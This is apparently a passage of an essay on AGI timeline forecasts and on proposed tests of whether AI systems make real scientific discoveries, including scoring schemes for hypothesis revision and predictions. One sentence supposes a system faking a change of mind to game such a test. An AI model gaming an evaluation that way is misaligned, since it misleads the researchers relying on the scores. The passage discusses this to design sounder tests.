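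Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He used to think superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but changed his mind after watching AI advance in fields where answers are easy to check. He also cites METR's findings as evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development.

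He argues first that AI should soon get good at AI research, because the field resembles mathematics in that many experiments are computer programs with a score at the end. Second, he argues that automated AI research would then produce systems that can do everything else. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he agrees with his critics that today's models lack basic learning abilities and can't simply take over white-collar work, so his forecast depends on automated researchers inventing the missing abilities. That might take the kind of judgement that scores don't train, which makes the second claim much less certain than the first.

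Two founders of Google DeepMind also expect rapid change. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who proposed the 1911 test, expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years. In November, according to Digg, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, and provisionally at 65%. He means a system that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can. Most people have never made a scientific discovery, so his forecast could come true without any change in how often AI produces an insight. Hassabis's prediction is bolder about science because his definition includes everything a human brain can do.

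The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil sees a roughly 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, meaning one that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, on the other side of the debate, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He has argued elsewhere that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour, so automating the labour would speed it up less than people assume. METR didn't think this bottleneck was likely to limit progress within 12 months, but said it wasn't confident and that its view had changed several times.

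The two men disagree less than it seems from their dates, since even a 20% chance before 2029 is a lot. The forecasting record is a reason to lean towards the shorter timelines for research whose answers are easy to check. It is not much help with open-ended research, where there is hardly any record.

### Picking a sign in advance

Many milestones that sound decisive in advance require only one kind of skill. Around 2023, Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be a general intelligence. Sanderson said it would be one more benchmark. In the 2026 interview *Grant Sanderson*, Patel concedes that Sanderson was right.

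A better sign of a step change would be something a system can't achieve just by improving at one kind of test. A single success could be luck, or the only result announced out of many attempts. In a step change in scientific insight, the success rate would rise by more than the trend from earlier years implied. To detect one, researchers would have to apply the same measure to each generation of systems.

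### New concepts and fruitful questions

Asimov Press proposes that disruptive science can be recognised by the new conceptual vocabulary it introduces. William Farr's records of cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London show why vocabulary matters. Farr found that deaths were more common on low ground and blamed bad air collecting there. Low-lying districts were also closer to the polluted Thames, but he had organised his data around air. A system trained on his records could have predicted the next outbreak very well without arriving at the concept of contaminated water.

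Shalyt and colleagues sort physics discoveries into new solutions, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks. They list examples of AI discoveries for the first two, including formulas for particle scattering, and put a question mark under the third. The agents in Ahmad's society rarely introduced even a new method or measure.

One could count how many independent groups use a concept in their own calculations a few years after a system introduces it. Mentions and citations alone would be easy to inflate, because agents can cite each other and a company can promote a name. A system's builders can also put a concept into it without noticing. In the late 1970s, Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician seemed to rediscover prime numbers, but many of its concepts were already implicit in how the program represented mathematics.

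Shalyt and colleagues also emphasize asking the right questions. Current systems choose questions within a topic. Clune, for example, describes telling The AI Scientist to find something interesting to study about how AI learns. The results so far are mixed. The phage agents followed up an oddity that nobody had mentioned, while an expert gave low marks to most of the proposals from Station's agents.

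A fair test would mix a system's questions with human ones, assign them at random to laboratories that don't know which are which, and compare the results after several years. If 10% of the human questions and 20% of the system's proved productive, the test would need about 200 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The system's builders would have to commit to its full list of questions beforehand, or they could submit only the most promising ones. The test would also need a strict definition of "productive", since a safe question nearly always leads to a publishable paper.

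### Work that builds on itself

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in the 1970s that scientists should judge whole research programmes rather than single theories. A programme is progressive if each new version of its theory predicts unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if scientists only adjust the theory to fit facts that others have found.

For an AI scientist system, this would mean that its tenth result depends on something it learned from the first nine. A long list of papers that cite each other doesn't show that, because a system can produce many variants of one benchmark. Researchers could test this by running two copies of the system with the same budget, giving one the full archive of its earlier work and the other only what people knew at the start. If both did equally well, the earlier work didn't help.

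Autonomous systems have so far shown little sign of such accumulation. Station's agents shared their papers but made little further progress after the first third of each run. The clearest case of AI results building on each other is AI development itself, where Claude helps build the next Claude. METR found that people still lead that work, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs of fully autonomous contributions.

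### Dropping a favourite, and being right in advance

Ríos-García and colleagues treat revising a belief after contrary evidence as a mark of scientific reasoning. The idea goes back at least to Karl Popper, who thought scientists should try to refute their own theories. But Shalyt and colleagues also want systems that hold on to risky hypotheses long enough to test them. A test that rewarded only giving up hypotheses would penalize persistence like Copernicus's.

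A test therefore needs cases of both kinds. In some, the system's favoured hypothesis is false. In others it is true, but a faulty instrument produces data against it, as a badly connected cable once did for the neutrino physicists in Italy. The score could be

$$\text{score} = P(\text{drops it} \mid \text{false}) - P(\text{drops it} \mid \text{true})$$

A system that drops 80% of its false favourites and 20% of its true ones scores 0.6, while one that drops everything scores zero. A system could still fake a change of mind by claiming to favour a hypothesis it expected to fail. Researchers could prevent this by counting only hypotheses to which the system had already assigned a high probability and committed much of its budget. Existing systems keep bad ideas and drop good ones. One agent submitted the isopropyl ester it had just ruled out, and the agents in the Princeton shadow evaluations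 abandoned good directions because of poor data.

Confirmed predictions are the most traditional sign. The public register of hypotheses that Bisht and colleagues proposed would provide the record that a test needs. An easy prediction should earn nothing, so researchers could also record what experts expect and compare the two. If the system gave probability $q$ to what actually happened and the experts gave it $p$, the system earns

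$$\log_2 \frac{q}{p} \text{ bits}$$

Suppose experts assign a surprising result a 5% chance and the system assigns it 80%. The system gains 4 bits if the result occurs and loses about 2.2 if it doesn't. If it had assigned 99% and been wrong, it would have lost about 6.6, so exaggerating confidence risks a much larger loss. A system that repeats the experts' probabilities scores zero. Its builders could still cheat by registering thousands of predictions under different names and publishing only the correct ones, unless every entry stays public.

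Laboratories have confirmed some predictions from Google's Co-Scientist, but without such a register nobody can score them in bits. A high score alone wouldn't show understanding, because Krenn and colleagues' oracle would get one too. To show understanding, the system would also have to register its explanation and use it to answer what-if questions before anyone ran the experiments.
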